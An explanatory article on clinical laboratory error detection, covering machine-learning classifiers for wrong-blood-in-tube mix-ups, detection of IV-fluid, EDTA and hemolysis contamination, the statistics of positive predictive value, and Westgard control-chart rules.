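A classifier learns its own rule for combining the changes, but it needs thousands of labeled examples. Hospital records don't mark which past results came from the wrong patient, so researchers create errors by swapping results. In the podcast *A machine learning model for the routine detection of wrong blood*, Farrell (2023) notes that laboratory staff are doing well if they find a handful of real errors in a year, while a computer can generate tens of thousands.

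Graham's team in Philadelphia tried to imitate the way real mix-ups arise, as described in *A machine learning approach to protect patients from blood tube mix ups* (Graham, 2024). A program looked for two patients in the same department whose samples were taken at about the same time, replaced one patient's results with the other's, and calculated the differences from the first patient's previous sample. It repeated this until half of the pairs in the data were false. Sürmeli and colleagues grouped samples from a German hospital by ward and 24-hour period, and swapped results within each group until about half of its pairs were false. Many earlier studies swapped results at random across the whole hospital.

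Researchers also remove the samples that a classifier would find hardest. Sürmeli and colleagues kept 523,844 of 799,721 samples after dropping patients with only one sample, blood counts with missing values, and samples taken within 90 days after a transfusion, which puts a donor's red cells into the patient's blood. Graham's team included only inpatients with another blood count in the previous seven days. The reported performance therefore does not apply to many of a laboratory's patients.

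Sürmeli and colleagues used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether MCV rose by more than a certain amount. The researchers describe the resulting boundary between sound and false pairs as a set of complex delta check rules that involve several analytes. In this sense the model is still a delta check, but the limit for one analyte depends on how the others changed.

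### How much the extra analytes add

Sürmeli and colleagues trained models on every possible combination of nine blood-count analytes. MCV was the best single analyte, and the best pair was MCV with red cell distribution width (RDW), a measure of how much a person's red cells differ in size. MCV and RDW both have a low index of individuality.

They ranked the models by F1 score, the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity. Their abstract gives a score above 90% with three analytes, but in the detailed results the best three-analyte model scored 89.8% in cross-validation and 89.6% on later data reserved for testing. With all nine analytes, the score on the later data was 92.8%, and the gains from adding analytes after the sixth were negligible.

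The F1 score of 90% was measured on data in which half the pairs are false. To estimate the PPV in a laboratory, Sürmeli and colleagues recalculated it for an error rate of 0.5%. The table gives their figures for four of the models. The last column adjusts their results at 80% sensitivity to an error rate of 1 in 3,500, which Graham's team uses.

| Analytes in the model | PPV at 0.5% errors, 80% sensitivity | PPV at 0.5% errors, 50% sensitivity | PPV at 1 in 3,500, 80% sensitivity |
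|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (MCV) | 4.9% | 29.6% | 0.3% |
| 3 (hemoglobin, MCV, RDW) | 8.8% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 19.3% | 32.8% | 1.3% |
| 9 | 17.3% | 34.2% | 1.2% |

Using six analytes instead of one raises the PPV about fourfold at the same sensitivity. The assumed error rate matters even more, since PPVs in the last column are about fifteen times lower than in the first. Sürmeli and colleagues say the PPVs may be too low for clinical use. The remaining errors are hard to remove. Most missed swaps lay among the sound pairs, probably because the two patients happened to have similar blood results.

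More tests and a longer history can help. Mitani, Doi and colleagues, in *Highly accurate and explainable detection of specimen mix-up* (2020), used 15 common blood-count and chemistry tests and required each sample to have results for at least 11. Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria (2024), in *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control*, report the PPV of three methods on Mitani's test data: 0.4% for ordinary delta checks, 2.0% for the weighted index of Yamashita and colleagues, and 43.5% for the trained classifier. All three figures depend on the share of errors in the test data, but the order of the methods and the size of the gaps are informative.

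The results of a live run were less favorable. According to Lorde and colleagues, Rosenbaum and Baron trained a classifier on 11 chemistry analytes from patients tested twice within 36 hours, then applied it to results as the laboratory produced them. It flagged 217 samples. Rosenbaum and Baron read the records of 23 of these patients and concluded that the patients' condition or treatment, such as dialysis, explained most of the changes. They still considered the classifier worthwhile because it would give staff fewer results to review than the existing delta checks. Combining analytes does not solve the kidney unit's problem, since dialysis changes several of them at once.

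### How specific the classifier must be

To reach the 20% PPV that the Philadelphia clinicians asked for, a classifier with 90% sensitivity needs a specificity of about 99.9% if 1 tube in 3,500 is wrong. Rearranging the PPV formula gives the false alarm rate that a laboratory can afford:

1 − specificity = sensitivity × prevalence × (1 − PPV) / (PPV × (1 − prevalence))

If 10 of 35,000 tubes (1 in 3,500) hold the wrong blood, a classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 9 of them. For those 9 to make up at least 20% of all flags, the classifier can flag no more than 36 of the other 34,990 tubes, or about 0.1%. The best classifier in Farrell's earlier simulations had a sensitivity and specificity of about 99%. Farrell calculated that only 3% of its flags would be correct if 0.03% of tubes held the wrong blood, which is a realistic rate.

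Most classifiers give each pair a score between 0 and 1, and the laboratory chooses the score at which to flag a pair. If a model is well calibrated for training data in which half the pairs are false, its scores overstate the probability of an error in real use, where errors are much rarer. In the training data, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that the pair is false. Real tubes start with odds of about 1 to 3,499 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of about 19 to 3,499, a probability of 0.5%. Even a score of 0.999 corresponds to only 22%.

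Graham found the same pattern in practice. His team set aside about 11,000 samples, including only three simulated errors to match published error rates. With a cutoff of 0.95, the model caught all three errors but also flagged 61 error-free samples, for a PPV of 5%. A cutoff of 0.99 raised the PPV to just under 9%, and a still higher cutoff raised it to 21% (3 correct flags out of 14). Raising the cutoff further made the model miss one of the three errors.

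The team had reached the clinicians' figure, but on very little evidence. Three correct flags out of 14 are compatible with a true PPV from about 5% to 51%, and catching three errors out of three is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 29%. The team also chose the cutoff and measured performance on the same samples, which tends to inflate the measured performance. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) reports the full range of PPVs across cutoffs from the team's 2025 article: 1% to 67% for blood counts that include a breakdown of the white cells, and 1% to 75% for those that do not.

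### Fewer flags after barcode scanning

The Philadelphia team could also test its model using a change in hospital procedure. Some years earlier, the hospital had begun requiring staff to scan barcodes on both the patient's wristband and the tube when drawing blood. Scanning reduces mix-ups but should not affect how patients' blood changes from day to day. If the model was detecting real errors, its flags should have become rarer once scanning began.

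On the Clinical Chemistry Podcast, Stephen Master, who heads the hospital's laboratory medicine division, said that the model predicted errors at roughly the published rate before scanning began. It initially predicted none afterwards, but the team had little data from that period. With more data, the rate after scanning was above zero but still significantly lower than before. Master called this strong corroborative evidence that the model detects real errors.

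If four out of five flags had been false, as the clinicians were prepared to accept, scanning could have reduced the number of flags by at most a fifth. A much larger drop would suggest that most of the earlier flags were correct, unless something else also changed, such as the analyzers or the mix of patients. The comparison cannot confirm that any individual flag was correct.

Scanning also makes the remaining flags less likely to be correct. If it cut errors tenfold, from 1 in 3,500 to 1 in 35,000, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and a PPV of 20% would see its PPV fall to about 2.4%. Master argued that the model is still worth having because a single mix-up can be so harmful and many hospitals cannot yet afford full barcode scanning.

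### A trial on real samples

In *A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection of Wrong Blood* (2023), Farrell, Makuni and colleagues tested a classifier on real errors and checked its flags with an independent method. They trained the model on 135,128 current and previous blood counts. It used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Unlike earlier models, it could handle missing values.

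For 22 weeks, the researchers applied the model to routine samples in a public hospital laboratory. It scored 38,187 blood counts, all of which had already passed the laboratory's usual checks. At the end of each week, they took the five results with the highest scores and tested each patient's current and previous samples for blood group and red cell phenotype. The phenotype is a wider set of inherited markers on the cells, which can distinguish many people who share a blood group. If the markers differ, the two tubes almost certainly hold blood from different people.

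Of the 110 samples tested, 12 were errors, a PPV of 10.9%. With so few errors, the true figure could be from about 6% to 18%. Farrell says the model found errors at six times the rate of the laboratory's standard procedures. The result is also far better than chance. If 1 in 1,000 results was a mix-up, 110 random samples would contain about 0.1 errors on average.

In the trial, unlike in the simulations, the classifier found real mix-ups that the laboratory's routine checks had missed. But the share of errors it found is unknown, because nobody tested the other 38,077 results. The table gives the share that the 12 errors would represent under three of the error rates from the first section. The third is the rate of undetected errors in the blood-typing pilot at a different institution.

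| Assumed error rate | Errors expected in 38,187 results | Share found in the trial | Highest PPV possible with 110 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,500 | 11 | About all | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 38 | 31% | 35% |
| 3.17 in 1,000 | 121 | 10% | Nearly 100% |

At the lowest rate, even a perfect classifier would have had a PPV of about 10%, because there would have been too few errors to fill the 110 places. At the highest rate, a PPV of 10.9% would mean the model missed nine errors in ten. The trial's results cannot show which case applies.

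To narrow the range, the researchers would have had to test a random sample of the results that the model did not select. When errors are rare, that sample must be large. Even if they tested 1,000 results and found no errors, the true error rate among the unselected results could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Sürmeli and colleagues note that in routine practice the laboratory has often thrown away the earlier sample, and that the patient's other tubes may not help because a labeling mistake can affect just one of them. They recommend that researchers report upper and lower bounds for both error rates and model performance.

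### Five samples a week or a fixed cutoff

In the trial, the five samples with the highest scores were reviewed each week, however high or low those scores were. This keeps the workload constant and uses only the order of the scores, so a score of 0.99 need not mean a 99% chance of wrong blood in tube. If a new analyzer raised every score slightly, the same five samples would probably still rank highest.

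The disadvantage of flagging the five highest scores each week is that the number of flags stays the same however many errors occur. In a week without errors, all five flags are false, and in a week with eight errors, the laboratory misses at least three. The laboratory also can't identify the five highest scores until the week ends, and by then doctors have acted on the results. Farrell accepted this for a study but not for routine use.

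A fixed cutoff lets the laboratory hold a suspect result before releasing it. The number of flags then rises when there are more errors, but also when the patients or the analyzers change. Each flag creates work, and Graham gives the examples of repeating a measurement, which delays other samples, and calling the doctor to ask whether they ordered the test.

Farrell and colleagues used the trial data to propose two cutoffs. The lower one, which Farrell expects to appeal to transfusion departments, has a PPV of just over 10%. The higher one flags only 4 results in 10,000, has a PPV of 60% and finds three-quarters of the errors the lower one finds. In the trial, those rates amount to about 15 flags, 9 of them correct, which is compatible with a true PPV from about 32% to 84%. The researchers also chose the higher cutoff after they knew which samples were errors. Farrell says both cutoffs need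 more data.

A laboratory could combine the two approaches by deciding how many flags its staff can investigate and setting the cutoff that would have produced that number in recent months. It would then need to adjust the cutoff whenever the number of flags changed, and find out whether a change in errors or something else was the cause. Staff also need a test that can confirm whether a flagged sample is wrong blood in tube. In Farrell's earlier simulations, letting staff overrule the classifier reduced accuracy, so he recommends sending its flags directly to further investigation.

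### What simulated errors can and cannot show

Simulated errors are useful for comparing methods because two classifiers can be tested on the same swapped results. The one that finds more swaps at the same false alarm rate is better at that task. Simulation also provides enough errors to measure sensitivity precisely, which the trial could not do with 12 errors.

Testing on simulated swaps is less reliable as a prediction of performance in a laboratory, because the measured sensitivity applies only to the kind of swap that the researchers made. Random swaps may be easier to catch than real ones, as in the Calgary simulation. Swapping within wards is more realistic, but it still assumes that any two patients on a ward are equally likely to be confused. Sürmeli and colleagues note that the effect of the swapping method on measured performance still needs study.

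Some of the pairs labeled as sound also contain real errors that nobody noticed, as Graham acknowledged in answer to an audience question. If the rate from the blood-typing pilot applied to his 11,000 test samples, about 35 of them would be mislabeled this way. If some of the 11 apparent false alarms at his best cutoff were among those 35, the true PPV would be higher than 21%. Hidden errors therefore make a classifier look worse than it is, which counteracts the inflated performance from swaps that are too easy, but nobody knows which effect is larger.

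Collecting real errors can reduce the dependence on simulation. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad review newer models, including one that Tortosa-Carreres and colleagues developed for hospitalized patients. Half of the errors in their data were real and the rest were simulated. They tested the model on two external groups of 800 and 460 cases, of which 5% were errors. Sensitivity was at least 90% and specificity was 98 to 99%. In the original hospital's data, the model outperformed a method based on the Mahalanobis distance.

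This is better evidence that a model can work outside the hospital where its developers trained it. But errors made up 5% of the cases, about 175 times the rate of 1 in 3,500. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the PPV is 83% when 5% of cases are errors and 2.5% when 1 in 3,500 are. The 800 cases are also too few to show whether a model meets the clinicians' requirement, because a specificity of 99.9% would produce fewer than one false flag on average among the 760 sound ones. And as in the Barcelona test of delta checks, researchers who use real errors can collect only the ones somebody noticed.

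Developers of out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors for AI models have much the same difficulty. They usually choose the anomalous test inputs themselves, so the measured sensitivity applies only to those inputs. A detector for a vision model trained on daytime images may reject every night scene and still accept a daytime image from a slightly faulty camera. The laboratory studies suggest two ways to make such tests more informative. Developers can mix the anomalies into ordinary inputs at a realistic rate, and then run the detector on live inputs and investigate the ones with the highest scores. The second step requires an independent way to check whether an input was wrong. Farrell and colleagues had blood groups for this, but many AI systems have no equivalent.

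### Use in laboratories by 2026

These classifiers are not yet a normal part of laboratory work. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad searched the literature up to August 2026 and, in their discussion of these classifiers, named no laboratory that uses one routinely. They see a shift from early demonstrations to broader validation, but found fewer prospective and operational studies than retrospective ones. In Philadelphia, Graham said in 2024 that his team would spend the next few months working out how to connect the model to the laboratory's software. In 2025, Master still described the deployment as a work in progress.

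Laboratory software is one obstacle to using these classifiers. A classifier has to receive each new result, find the patient's previous one and return a score before the laboratory releases the report. Farrell's hospital IT department told him that connecting the model to its existing systems in real time would be slow and expensive. He wants laboratory software companies to let customers add such models. Master expects regulation to be less of an obstacle, since an alert about a possible labeling error is not a diagnostic result.

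Developers also don't know how much each new laboratory would have to retrain a model. Farrell and colleagues trained and tested their model in the same laboratory, and released it publicly for others to try. The Philadelphia team showed that the approach works in children, but it trained a new model on its own patients. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe work by Seok and colleagues, who developed classifiers for mix-ups in tumor marker tests and evaluated them on 215,339 results from three other laboratories. The classifiers performed better than conventional delta checks, but their performance varied by laboratory and marker. A laboratory that adopts such a model would therefore need to measure the model's false alarm rate on local samples before setting a cutoff.

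## Rules for contaminated and damaged samples

Delta checks and wrong-blood classifiers need an earlier sample from the same patient, and many patients have none. But a laboratory can look for some faults in a single sample, because each fault changes several results in predictable directions. Fluid from a drip dilutes the blood, an additive from another tube changes its chemistry, and rough handling bursts its red cells.

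### Impossible values and combinations

The simplest check is a feasibility limit, which holds back any result that no living patient could have. Shean, Maucione and Spies (2025), in *Intravenous fluid-induced specimen contamination and detection strategies in clinical laboratories*, give the example of a potassium level incompatible with life. Such a limit causes few false alarms, but it must allow the extreme values found in the sickest patients, so many wrong results pass.

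In the Clinical Chemistry Podcast episode *Automating the Detection of IV Fluid Contamination Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Nick Spies, a pathologist then at Washington University in St. Louis, described a confused patient on a drip of saline with 5% dextrose (glucose). The first blood panel showed a glucose of about 1,000 mg/dL, roughly ten times normal, and the doctors gave insulin. The patient soon had a seizure, and a fingerstick test found almost no glucose. Spies thinks dextrose probably contaminated the first sample. A feasibility limit would not have flagged the result, because it has to allow for a glucose of 1,000 mg/dL, which uncontrolled diabetes can produce.

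Rules that combine results can be stricter. Direct bilirubin is a part of total bilirubin, so it cannot exceed it. According to Titus (2022) in the magazine *CAP Today*, the Mayo Clinic's central laboratory checks for violations of this rule, and also checks the ratio of sodium to chloride and the anion gap. The anion gap is sodium minus the sum of chloride and bicarbonate, and is normally positive because blood contains other negatively charged substances that the panel does not measure.

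Potassium-EDTA contamination causes a more complex pattern. Blood-count tubes contain this additive because it prevents clotting by binding calcium. If a collector touches such a tube with the tip of a syringe and then fills a chemistry tube, the syringe may carry some EDTA into the sample. Potassium then rises, and calcium, magnesium and zinc fall. The enzyme alkaline phosphatase (ALP) needs zinc, so its activity may also fall, as *Pathophysiology and causes of hyperkalemia* explains. Kidney failure can also raise potassium and lower calcium, but it does not usually lower magnesium and ALP.

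Withholding a result because of one sample fault can hide evidence of another. Cornes (2017), in *Unexpected hypocalcaemia in a haemolysed sample*, describes a patient with a calcium of 1.65 mmol/L, far below normal. The laboratory had withheld the potassium result because red cells had burst in the sample, so nobody saw the usual clue to EDTA contamination. A second sample gave a calcium of 2.32 mmol/L and an ALP of 65 IU/L, up from 29. Cornes concluded that EDTA was the most likely cause and that the low calcium and ALP together had pointed to it.

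The pattern is clear only when a lot of EDTA gets into the sample. *The Order of Draw during Blood Collection*, a systematic review, describes two studies of samples with high potassium. One found EDTA in 28 of 117 samples and the other in 9 of 289. The first study's investigators concluded that only measuring EDTA directly can reliably detect small amounts. Laboratories can make that measurement to confirm suspected contamination.

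### How IV fluid changes a whole panel

Intravenous (IV) fluid gets into a sample when someone draws blood from, or just downstream of, a catheter that carries an infusion. If a fraction m of the sample is fluid, each result becomes a weighted average:

measured value = (1 − m) × true value + m × value in the fluid

Normal saline contains 154 mmol/L each of sodium and chloride. Lactated Ringer's solution is closer to blood, with 130 mmol/L of sodium, 109 of chloride, 4 of potassium and some calcium. Five percent dextrose in water contains 5,000 mg/dL of glucose and no salts. The table applies the formula to a healthy patient's sample, with a tenth of it replaced by each fluid in turn. The ranges are typical for adults.

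| Analyte | Usual range | True value | 10% saline | 10% lactated Ringer's | 10% dextrose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 135–145 | 138 | 139.6 | 137.2 | 124.2 |
| Chloride (mmol/L) | 98–107 | 100 | 105.4 | 100.9 | 90.0 |
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 3.5–5.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Bicarbonate (mmol/L) | 22–29 | 26 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Calcium (mg/dL) | 8.5–10.2 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
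| Glucose (mg/dL) | 70–99 fasting | 90 | 81 | 81 | 581 |

With saline or Ringer's, every result stays within its range. The panel could belong to another healthy person, and only the shared direction of the changes reveals the contamination. Dextrose moves glucose and sodium far out of range, but the values are still possible. Real diabetic crises also combine high glucose with low sodium, because glucose draws water out of cells. If dextrose solution made up only 1% of the sample, glucose would be 139 and sodium 136.6, as they might be after a meal.

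The anion gap is of limited help in detecting saline contamination. Shean and colleagues quote a rule that flags a sample when chloride is above 110 mmol/L and the gap is negative. But saline has equal amounts of sodium and chloride, so its own gap is zero. Mixing it in lowers this patient's gap from 12 to 10.8, and no amount of saline could make it negative.

In *Impact and frequency of IV fluid contamination on basic metabolic panel results*, Spies and Farnsworth (2024) ran this calculation on 928,742 real panels. With 10% saline, 51% of calcium results and 21% of potassium results would get the wrong label (normal, abnormal or critical). Some errors would hide illness, since 6.7% of high potassium results would look normal. They also estimated the dilution in samples that staff had caught by comparing them with fresh samples taken within four hours. The median was 18% for fluids with dextrose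 and 24% for the others, so staff mostly noticed contamination well above the level that already misleads doctors.

### From fixed rules to a map of normal panels

Researchers have written rules for contamination by particular fluids, such as dextrose. Baron and colleagues trained decision trees on very high glucose results and reduced them to one rule, which flags a glucose above 800 mg/dL with an anion gap below 15. The gap helps because diabetic crises often produce acids that raise it, while dextrose does not. Lorde and colleagues report that, in use, the rule identified only 14 of 43 contaminated samples with glucose above about 500 mg/dL. The high glucose threshold may explain this. The sample from the patient in the table would need to be about 14% dextrose fluid to reach 800, so the rule would miss the one with a glucose of 581.

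Other rules detect dilution itself. Rios Campillo, Sanz de Pedro and colleagues, in *Design of an algorithm for the detection of intravenous fluid contamination*, used substances that IV fluids do not usually contain, so their method works whatever the fluid. It needs an earlier result for comparison and flags a sample as contaminated if more than 60% of these substances have fallen by more than 20%. According to Shean and colleagues, this caught about 64% of contaminated samples and wrongly flagged about 5% of clean ones, too many for a busy laboratory. Newbigging and colleagues instead matched results to the pattern of each fluid. Their rules flagged at most 7 samples in 10,000, and 92% of the flags were correct, but the rules probably miss mild contamination.

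Spies and colleagues tried to detect contamination without hand-written rules or an earlier result. They used UMAP to place more than 2.5 million metabolic panels on a two-dimensional map, where panels with similar results lie close together. Most panels formed a dense center, with several arms extending outward. Simulated contaminated panels fell along these arms, and those containing more fluid lay further out. At each point on the map, an "enrichment score" compares the density of simulated contaminated panels with the density of real ones. A new panel gets the score at its position.

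The researchers built the map from unlabeled panels, but the score still depends on which fluids they simulated. With the cutoff set to flag 3 panels per 1,000, experts reviewed 100 consecutive flags and judged 78 correct. Staff had missed 58 of the contaminated panels. CLN's *Preanalytical Errors Identified Via Machine Learning Without Expert Labeling* (2024) reports that 49 of these showed critical results, which are values extreme enough that they may call for urgent treatment.

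However, the method missed most cases of mild dilution, flagging only 3% of simulated panels with 10% saline. As the table shows, these panels resemble those of healthy people, so they fall in the dense center of the map.

### How many flags are correct?

The group's next model combined several classifiers, some trained for particular fluids. Spies, Militello and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective and External Validation of an Ensemble Learning Approach*, report a sensitivity of 85.8% and a specificity of 99.3% at their own institution, and 100% and 98.0% elsewhere. Over a year of new results, the model flagged 2.5% of panels, while staff using the existing checks identified 0.1% as contaminated.

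The small difference in specificity greatly affects what the 2.5% means. If p is the share of panels that are contaminated, then:

flag rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

With the first pair of figures, a flag rate of 2.5% implies that about 2.1% of panels were contaminated and 73% of flags were correct. With the second pair, the same flag rate implies that only 0.5% were contaminated and 20% of flags were correct. Direct estimates of the contamination rate range from about 0.01% in laboratories' own reports to about 1% in the judgment of some experts, so they don't establish which pair is right.

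A blood group can confirm that tubes were swapped, and a chemical test can confirm EDTA contamination. Saline has no such marker, since blood already contains sodium and chloride. Researchers therefore rely on experts to identify saline contamination, but experts also make mistakes. Spies, Hubler and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Underperforms Experts in Detecting IV Fluid Contamination*, asked eight trained healthcare workers to tell real panels from simulated contaminated ones. The test used 30 panels for saline and 30 for saline with dextrose, at dilutions of 10% and 25%. The confidence interval for the workers' accuracy was 73–80% in both sets.

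The language model GPT-4 did worse, at 57–71% for saline and 57% for saline with dextrose. Reported confidence was unrelated to whether an answer was correct. The test dates from November 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. In 2026, Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad still cited GPT-4 as their only example of a language model tested on this task.

Newer models have generally interpreted laboratory results well. Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, gave 100 textbook cases to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models' main diagnoses fully matched the reference answer in 88%, 84% and 82% of cases, respectively. The study was not designed to test contamination, and a model can interpret a panel well without noticing that the sample was bad. GPT-4's result is therefore poor evidence about whether current models would notice a bad sample.

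### Transfusions after diluted blood counts

In a blood count, dilution with IV fluid lowers everything by the same proportion because the fluid contains no blood cells. *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts* (Maucione, McLamb and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of possible harm. The researchers looked in hospitals in Utah and St. Louis for drops in hemoglobin, platelets and white cells that reversed in the next sample. This requires three blood counts, with the earlier and later ones each within 48 hours of the middle one. Because the method needs the later count, it can measure the problem afterwards but cannot stop a result before doctors see it.

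The researchers trained a model for each institution on results from 2021 to 2023, about 1.2 million sets of three counts in all, and simulated dilution in half of them. Experts reviewed the charts for 1,000 randomly chosen sets at each institution. The researchers then applied the models to all results from 2024.

| | Utah | St. Louis |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity against chart review | 40% | 35% |
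| PPV against chart review | 81% | 81% |
| Sets of three counts in 2024 | 110,299 | 322,205 |
| Classified as contaminated | 2,208 (2.0%) | 7,559 (2.3%) |
| Transfusions with a set of three counts | 7,632 | 27,980 |
| Classified as potentially unnecessary | 686 (9%) | 1,690 (6%) |

A red cell transfusion was considered potentially unnecessary if the model classified the preceding blood count as contaminated and hemoglobin afterwards was above 8 g/dL and higher than in both earlier samples. The two hemoglobin conditions were meant to exclude patients who needed blood anyway or were bleeding. Chart reviewers agreed with this classification for 158 of 165 transfusions (96%).

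That figure is probably too high, because the researchers developed the conditions on the same transfusions. Without the extra conditions, only 53–55% of the model's flags in this group were correct. A transfusion itself raises hemoglobin, which can look like recovery from a diluted sample. Nobody reviewed all 2,376 transfusions in the final count or tested the blood for IV fluid.

Other samples do support the classification of the blood counts. In St. Louis, 4,143 metabolic panels were taken within five minutes of a blood count that the model had put at 10% dilution or more, and a separate model found contamination in 82% of them. But both blood count models missed most of the contaminated counts that chart reviewers found. Even so, a transfusion usually does little harm. Maucione and colleagues cite a reaction rate of 0.1 to 0.2%, which would mean two to five reactions among the 2,376 transfusions.

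### Measuring the damage directly

Burst red cells are easier to deal with because the analyzer can measure the hemoglobin they release, which is red and absorbs light strongly at certain wavelengths. *Detecting and Handling Hemolysis Using Serum Indices* (Katzman and Baumann, 2016) describes an analyzer that compares absorption at 570 and 600 nanometers and corrects for fat in the sample. The result is the hemolysis index, which on some analyzers roughly equals the hemoglobin concentration in mg/dL. The index replaces a technician's judgment of how pink the sample looks.

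Hemolysis, the rupture of red blood cells, affects some tests much more than others. Potassium is more than 20 times as concentrated in red cells as in serum, the liquid part of clotted blood, and the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase is more than 150 times as concentrated. The released hemoglobin also interferes with tests that measure color. At the Mayo Clinic, software compares the sample's hemolysis index with a separate limit for each test. If the index exceeds the potassium limit, the laboratory withholds the potassium result, releases the rest of the panel and asks for a new sample.

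The rule still depends on the software reading the index correctly. Darci Block, co-director of the Mayo laboratory, told a conference that a new instrument reported hemolysis with a different message from the old one. Nobody had updated the software to recognize the new message, so it failed to hold results for three tests until a technician noticed. Block said that running real samples through the whole system would have exposed the fault.

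### Setting limits by their effect on the decision

Manufacturers usually give one hemolysis limit per test, often based on a single concentration of the analyte. For the liver enzyme aspartate aminotransferase (AST), a single limit causes many needless sample rejections. Burst cells add about the same amount of AST whatever the patient's own level, so the relative error shrinks as that level rises. Tang and van Wijk, in *Can we use smarter hemolysis thresholds to reduce sample rejection rates?*, report that a hemolysis index of 100 raises an AST of 40 U/L by more than 20%, but an AST of 140 U/L by less than 10%.

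Suppose each unit of the index adds 0.1 U/L to the measured AST and the laboratory accepts an error of 20%. The highest acceptable index is then 0.20 × AST / 0.1, or twice the AST level. That gives a limit of 80 for an AST of 40, and 280 for an AST of 140. A single limit of 80 would reject many samples with high AST even though the error would not change the diagnosis.

Mayo's laboratory set higher limits for samples with higher AST, and rejections fell from 8.1% to 1.5%. This avoided 708 repeat collections in about a year. For direct bilirubin, rejections fell from 7% to 2.7%. Tang and van Wijk's former laboratory used the same approach for three tests and rejected an average of 3.1% of samples, compared with 14.4% under the manufacturer's limits. These figures measure the work saved, but neither account reports whether any of the additional results misled a doctor.

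Troponin T, a protein that signals heart damage, needs a different adjustment. Hemolysis lowers the result by a similar percentage at every concentration, so the size of the error doesn't justify varying the limit with concentration. The Mayo laboratory instead set a strict limit near the values doctors use to diagnose a heart attack and accepted slightly more hemolysis when troponin was low.

The acceptable amount of damage depends on how much it could change the answer that a doctor will act on. The same reasoning applies to diluted blood. Doctors often transfuse when hemoglobin falls below 7 g/dL. If the measured value y is below 7, dilution alone could explain the low result if m, the fraction of the sample that is fluid, is at least 1 − y/7. A result of 5.5 would require 21% fluid, but a result of 6.8 would require only 3%. At a measured hemoglobin of 12, dilution would not matter for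 this decision, because the true value would be even higher.

Shean and colleagues note that contamination below 5% may be hidden by normal variation, so none of the methods described here can enforce a limit of 3%. When a result is near the transfusion threshold and the sample came from a line, it is better to take a fresh sample from another site if the patient is stable and not bleeding.

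## Control samples and the Westgard rules

The checks described so far look for a fault in one patient's sample. An analyzer can also go out of adjustment and add a similar error to every result, which these checks can easily miss. To find such faults, laboratories measure control samples, which have a known expected value, and check whether the analyzer still gives the values it gave when it was working properly.

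### From a known sample to a chart

Laboratories usually buy control samples from a supplier and use at least two, often one with a normal concentration and one with an abnormal one. According to Paxton in *CAP Today*, US regulations require laboratories to run controls at no fewer than two concentrations once a day. *2025 Great Global QC Survey Results* (Sten Westgard, 2025), based on more than 1,280 responses, reports that 58% of laboratories ran controls once a day and 23% ran them three times a day.

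Staff first measure each control repeatedly while the analyzer is stable, and calculate the mean and SD of the results. They then express every later measurement as a distance from that mean:

z = (measured value − mean) / SD

If a glucose control has a mean of 100 mg/dL and an SD of 2, a reading of 105 gives z = 2.5. Staff or software plot these values in time order on a chart with lines at the mean and at 1, 2 and 3 SD on either side. The control limits are the lines that trigger a response when a value crosses them. *Internal quality control* (Westgard, 2003) traces the practice to Levey and Jennings, who adapted Walter Shewhart's industrial control charts for clinical laboratories in 1950.

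A laboratory has to calculate the SD from its own measurements. Westgard cites guidance to start with 20 measurements and build up to at least 100, because an SD calculated from a few values is unreliable. Manufacturers print acceptable ranges for their controls, but these are often much wider than limits based on the laboratory's own SD. *Patient-based quality control for glucometers* found that the manufacturer's limits for one glucose meter were 6 to 13 times the meter's actual SD. With a limit at 6 SD, a shift of 2 SD would cause a signal in about 3 of every 100,000 measurements.

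### Six rules for two kinds of error

A systematic error moves all results in the same direction, as when a calibration is wrong. A random error spreads them more widely in both directions, as when a pipette delivers uneven volumes. In 1981, Westgard and colleagues combined several rules so that a laboratory could check for both kinds of error on one chart. In the rules' names, the first number is usually how many measurements the rule needs, and the second is the limit in standard deviations (SD). A "run" is the group of patient samples that the laboratory accepts or rejects together.

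| Rule | Condition for a signal | Error it mainly detects |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2s | One value more than 2 SD from the mean | Either kind; originally a warning to check the other rules |
| 1-3s | One value more than 3 SD from the mean | Random, or a large systematic error |
| 2-2s | Two consecutive values beyond the same 2 SD limit | Systematic |
| R-4s | One value above +2 SD and another below −2 SD in the same run | Random |
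| 4-1s | Four consecutive values beyond the same 1 SD limit | Systematic |
| 10-x | Ten consecutive values on the same side of the mean | Systematic |

The next table applies the rules to an invented series of runs, each with two controls, A and B. Values are in SD from each control's mean. After run 3, staff replace a worn pipette part, and the analyzer's readings then gradually drift upward.

| Run | Control A | Control B | Rule newly broken |
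|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | −0.7 | None |
| 2 | −2.2 | +0.3 | 1-2s |
| 3 | +2.3 | −2.1 | R-4s |
| 4 | +0.5 | +0.2 | None |
| 5 | +1.2 | +0.6 | None |
| 6 | +1.4 | +1.1 | None |
| 7 | +1.3 | +1.6 | 4-1s |
| 8 | +2.4 | +2.1 | 2-2s and 10-x |
| 9 | +3.2 | +1.9 | 1-3s |

In run 2, the single value beyond 2 SD breaks no other rule, so under the 1981 scheme staff would accept the run. In run 3, the two controls deviate widely in opposite directions, which a shift cannot explain. From run 4 onward, every value is positive. Run 7 breaks the 4-1s rule because the last four values all exceed +1 SD, although none exceeds 2 SD. A laboratory that used only the 1-3s rule would have released the results of two more runs.

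### How false alarms add up

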